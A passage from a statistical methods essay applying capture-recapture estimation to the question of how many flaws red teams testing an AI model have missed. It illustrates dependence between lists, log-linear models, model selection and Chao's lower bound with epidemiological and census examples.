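Gerritse and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes such an estimate also report how it changes with θ. They show why with two groups of foreign nationals in the Netherlands, using the population register and a police register of suspects. Varying θ from 0.5 to 2 moves the estimate for people from Afghanistan, Iraq and Iran only from 30,679 to 39,935, but it moves the estimate for Polish people from 117,591 to 346,442. The Polish estimate changes more because the population register included only 21% of the Poles on the police register, compared with 81% of the Afghans, Iraqis and Iranians.

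Each team actually found 27.5% of the flaws, but because of their shared knowledge, each found 61% of the other's findings. This overlap makes the red-team estimate look fairly robust by that standard, since doubling θ raises the total by only 15%. High apparent coverage is therefore reassuring only if evidence other than the overlap supports it.

An odds ratio of 9 sounds extreme, and most people have little feeling for what it means. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, also use a simpler measure, φ, which is the second list's chance of including a case that the first list includes, divided by its chance of including a case that the first list misses. The total is then

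N = n₁ + φ × (b × n₁ ÷ m)

where b is the number of cases on the second list only. In the example, the second team finds 61% of the flaws that the first team found and 15% of those it missed, so φ is about 4. An analyst may find it easier to judge whether one team was four times as likely to find what the other had found than to judge an odds ratio of 9, although the two statements describe the same situation.

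### What could justify a range

The lower limit is usually easier to defend than the upper one. Sun and colleagues estimated the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from three samples, which together contained 306 people. Two samples came from treatment centres and a crisis shelter. The third came from fieldwork in which participants recruited others they knew, starting with a few whom treatment centres or syringe exchanges had selected. Because of this recruitment, the researchers thought people in one sample probably had a higher chance of being in another, so they set θ at 1 or more for every pair of samples.

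They tried three upper limits for θ, keeping the lower limit at 1. The 95% interval for the population was 429 to 561 with an upper limit of 3, 434 to 784 with 5, and 436 to 1,310 with 10. Raising the limit from 3 to 10 more than doubled the top of the interval but hardly changed the bottom. The way the samples arose supports the lower limit of 1, but gives no reason to choose an upper limit of 3 rather than 10.

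Likewise, evidence that two red teams used the same forums, tools or people supports a lower limit of 1 for the odds ratio, unless the developer divided up the work or some other arrangement made duplicates rarer. Even a modest upper limit can widen the range considerably. When Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues varied the dependence between the two interview projects in Kosovo, an odds ratio of about 2 raised the estimate from 9,691 deaths to 16,941.

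Census officials have used outside data to estimate θ. After a census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics surveys a sample of areas again and treats the census and the survey as two lists. Račinskij (2022), in *Adjusting for the dependence bias in the coverage estimation*, explains that people who miss the census also tend to miss the survey, and that nobody can correct for this without additional information. In 2001 and 2011, statisticians used a separate count of occupied households, which combined census returns with forms recording households that had not replied. They calculated odds ratios for households from this count and used them to adjust the number of people. The correction added about 230,000 people in 2001 and 584,000 in 2011, though part of it was for differences between people that the main method had not captured.

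A correction that suits one exercise may not suit the next. The Office for National Statistics adjusted its estimates for dependence in every local authority in 2011 but in only five in 2021, when it also used a different main method that accounted for more characteristics.

A red-team equivalent would be an area of the model where someone has counted the flaws by other means. A developer might choose one narrow topic, ask the model a long, fixed set of questions about it in every form the testers used, and see which failures each team had missed. The results would give a value of θ for that topic. Applying this value to the rest of the model assumes that the teams' searches were equally dependent there, much as the census method assumed equal dependence among similar households.

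Results from other systems can at least show which values of θ are plausible. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's searches for security holes, the counts imply a θ of at least 5.8 for the two runs of GLM-5.3 and at least 16 for the two runs of GPT-5.5. These values are probably too high for most pairs of red teams, which have less in common than two runs of one model, but they make a θ of 9 hard to dismiss.

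Provenance labels can also suggest a value for θ. In the example, the separate estimates for public-lore flaws and other flaws imply a θ of about 14 if there are no duplicates outside public lore, 7 if there is one, 4 if there are two and 3 if there are three. These values vary too much to give a precise θ, but none is close to 1.

A range for θ doesn't account for chance. At θ = 1, the 95% interval for the number of unseen flaws in the example runs from about 2 to 25. At θ = 9, both ends are nine times as high, about 17 and 224.

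### A later team as a check

An analyst can use a third report to test the estimate from the first two by writing down a prediction before reading it. Suppose the third team is similar to the others and also reports 55 findings. If the model had only 90 flaws, 55 would be 61% of them. The third team should therefore find about 61% of the 14 flaws the first two seem to have missed, or about 8 new ones.

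In the example, the third team finds about 14 flaws that the other two missed: 1.6 of the 2 lore flaws and 12.2 of the 121.5 others. The three teams have now found about 90 different flaws, which was supposed to be the total for the whole model, but about 110 remain.

One such result isn't conclusive. If the true total were 101 flaws, the upper end of the original estimate's 95% interval, we would expect about 13 new findings. Chance can also hide the problem, since a third team in this example would find 8 or fewer new flaws about 6% of the time. But if new flaws keep turning up after the number of known flaws reaches the estimated total, the estimate was too low.

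In the Brussels data, a two-list estimate from the fieldwork sample and the crisis shelter gave 272 people, fewer than the 306 already counted in the three samples. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign of strong positive dependence between the two sources.

Passing the check means much less if all three teams can find only the flaws that public jailbreak techniques expose. The third team will then report the one or two new flaws expected from the first two lists, even though there are 150 more that none of the teams can find.

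A team with different sources gives a much sharper test. Suppose the third team finds 20% of all flaws, whether or not public lore exposes them, and so reports 40. The first two lists predict 6 new findings, but the team makes about 25. Its list also shows how dependent the other two were:

| The third team's 40 findings | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 6.7 | 4.3 |
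| First team missed it | 4.3 | 24.7 |

The odds ratio is (6.7 × 24.7) ÷ (4.3 × 4.3), or about 9, which is the true value. Epidemiologists use the same check. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* applied an odds ratio of this kind, developed by the statistician Janet Wittes and colleagues, to three sources of reported cases.

Too few studies make this check. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Tassi, le Meur and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine overlap studies. Only one had a third source, and only four reported checking any of the method's assumptions.

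### Log-linear models

The three-list formula given earlier comes from the fullest log-linear model that three reports allow, and analysts often fit simpler versions. For each flaw, let X₁ be 1 if the first team found it and 0 if not, and define X₂ and X₃ in the same way. The fullest version is

log(expected number of flaws) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + β₃X₃ + γ₁₂X₁X₂ + γ₁₃X₁X₃ + γ₂₃X₂X₃

The β terms reflect how much each team found, and each γ is the log odds ratio between two teams. For flaws that nobody found, every X is 0, so their expected number is e^α. Leaving out a γ term means assuming that the two teams were independent, given the remaining terms.

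The choice of terms in the model can affect the estimate more than the data do. The table shows the results of applying four models to the average counts from three similar teams in the 200-flaw example, where 110 flaws actually remain unfound.

| Dependent pairs in the model | How it estimates the unseen flaws | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | By trial and error, since no simple formula exists | 9 | 99 |
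| First and second | Found by third only × found by first or second but not third ÷ found by third and at least one other | 12 | 102 |
| First and second, second and third | Found by first only × found by third only ÷ found by first and third but not second | 24 | 115 |
| All three | The three-list formula given earlier | 144 | 234 |

The model with one dependent pair is equivalent to merging the first two teams' reports into one list and comparing it with the third team's. This method fails here because the third team used the same lore. With the third team that finds 20% of every kind of flaw, merging gives the correct total. The merged list has 76.5 flaws, the third team's has 40, and they share 15.3, so the estimate is 76.5 × 40 ÷ 15.3 = 200. If two of three red teams shared staff or tools and the third had no connection to them, merging is a simple correction that needs no value for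 θ.

Crowcroft, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Under-reporting of pertussis in Ontario*, used such models to estimate cases of whooping cough from public health reports, laboratory results and records of hospital and emergency visits. They analysed infants separately because infants are more likely to be seriously ill and to reach a hospital. The three sources together listed 545 infants. The model that fitted best allowed laboratory results to depend on both other sources, as in the third row of the table. Hospital records alone listed 192 of the infants, and public health reports alone listed 71. The published totals imply that another 36 appeared in both of these sources but not in laboratory results. The estimate for unrecorded cases was therefore 192 × 71 ÷ 36 ≈ 379, making 924 in all.

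That figure assumes that, among infants with no laboratory result, a hospital visit made a public health report neither more nor less likely. If the odds ratio for these infants were 2, about 757 cases would be missing instead of 379. The model allowed for dependence in two of the three pairs of sources, but its estimate still depends on the assumption about the third pair.

Analysts often choose between models with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 200,000 cases, in which one source referred 20% of its cases to another. The eight standard models gave totals from 152,553 to 877,366. The model with the best AIC score gave 306,540. The model that assumed complete independence gave 199,910, almost exactly right, even though it had the worst fit. Its errors happened to cancel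 out, and an analyst could not have known to choose it without already knowing the true total.

AIC can only compare how well models fit the cases that somebody recorded. In a further simulation with 5,000 cases, the model that AIC nearly always chose among the standard models gave an average estimate of 8,053. In *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection*, however, Wesson et al. (2022) simulated five patterns of dependence between three lists, and models chosen by AIC gave accurate totals in most of them. The two results are compatible, since AIC does well when the candidate models can describe the true pattern. A red-team analyst would need to know how the teams had worked to tell whether the candidate models could do so.

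Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model*, used the correlations between several inspectors to estimate how many errors they had all missed. In a numerical analysis, this method did better than models that assumed independence. It can't correct an estimate from only two teams, because calculating their correlation requires already knowing how many flaws both missed.

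### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a more modest aim, which is to estimate the smallest number of unseen cases consistent with the counts. Let k be the number of teams, f₁ the number of flaws that exactly one team found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

unseen flaws ≥ (k − 1) ÷ (2k) × f₁² ÷ f₂

The formula allows some flaws to be much easier to find than others, but it assumes that each flaw is equally easy for every team to find and that the teams don't influence one another. If all flaws were equally easy to find, the estimate would equal the true number of missed flaws on average. When flaws differ, the hard ones add more to the missed total than f₁ and f₂ indicate, so the true number is higher than the estimate.

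With three similar teams in the 200-flaw example, f₁ is 41.25 and f₂ is 23.25. The lower bound is 41.25² ÷ (3 × 23.25), or about 24 unseen flaws. The bound holds, since 110 flaws remain, but a developer who mistook it for an estimate would greatly underestimate how many were missed.

For two lists, the bound becomes (a + b)² ÷ 4m, where a and b are the numbers of flaws that each team found and the other didn't. If a and b are equal, this equals the ordinary two-list figure of a × b ÷ m. In the two-team example, it again gives 13.8 unseen flaws.

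A Greek study of salmonella infections shows how this can create false confidence. In *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis*, Mellou, Saranti-Papasaranti and colleagues (2018) compared 3,161 cases reported by doctors with 3,444 from a reference laboratory. The lists shared 1,809 cases, and Chapman's formula gave a total of 6,017. The researchers also applied Chao's bound, which they describe as less affected by dependence, and attributed the similar result to the sources being independent. But the two-list bound for these counts is 6,029, and it would have been close to Chapman's figure however dependent the sources were, because the lists were of similar length. Their odds ratio of 1 doesn't show independence either, because it is circular in the same way as the one in the hepatitis study.

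The lower bound can also exceed the true number. This can happen when a developer gives two teams different areas to test, because duplicates become rare. False findings have a similar effect because they usually appear on only one list and so increase f₁.

McBurney, Kwong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, measured how large that effect can be. They merged hospital, emergency and billing records into one list because they assumed these sources depended on one another. They then combined Chao's method with terms for dependence between the remaining lists. A check of medical records suggested 91% of the cases that appeared only as a doctor's billing code were not whooping cough. Removing that share reduced the estimate for people aged one or over from 132,528 cases to 20,490. A person should therefore confirm the findings that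 only one team reported before anyone estimates the number of unseen flaws.

### Stating the result

A reader can redo all these calculations if the report gives the length of each list, the number of duplicates, the rule for matching findings and whatever the teams recorded about provenance. A single total hides the assumption that produced it. For the 200-flaw example, with 33 duplicates, one of them outside public lore, a short statement could read:

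Two red teams tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards. Each reported 55 flaws, and 33 flaws appeared in both reports, so 77 different flaws are known. Two findings count as one flaw if the same fix would stop both. If the teams had searched independently (an odds ratio of 1), about 15 flaws would remain to be found. They probably did not, because 32 of the 33 duplicates involve publicly known techniques. For odds ratios from 1 to 9, the number remaining ranges from about 15 to 132, before allowing for chance. The upper limit of 9 is a judgement about how much the teams had in common, and the true value could be higher. Separate estimates for flaws found with publicly known techniques and for other flaws suggest that about 100 remain in total, but this figure depends on the one duplicate that does not involve a publicly known technique. All these estimates exclude flaws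 that only future techniques could expose, and they count minor and serious flaws equally.
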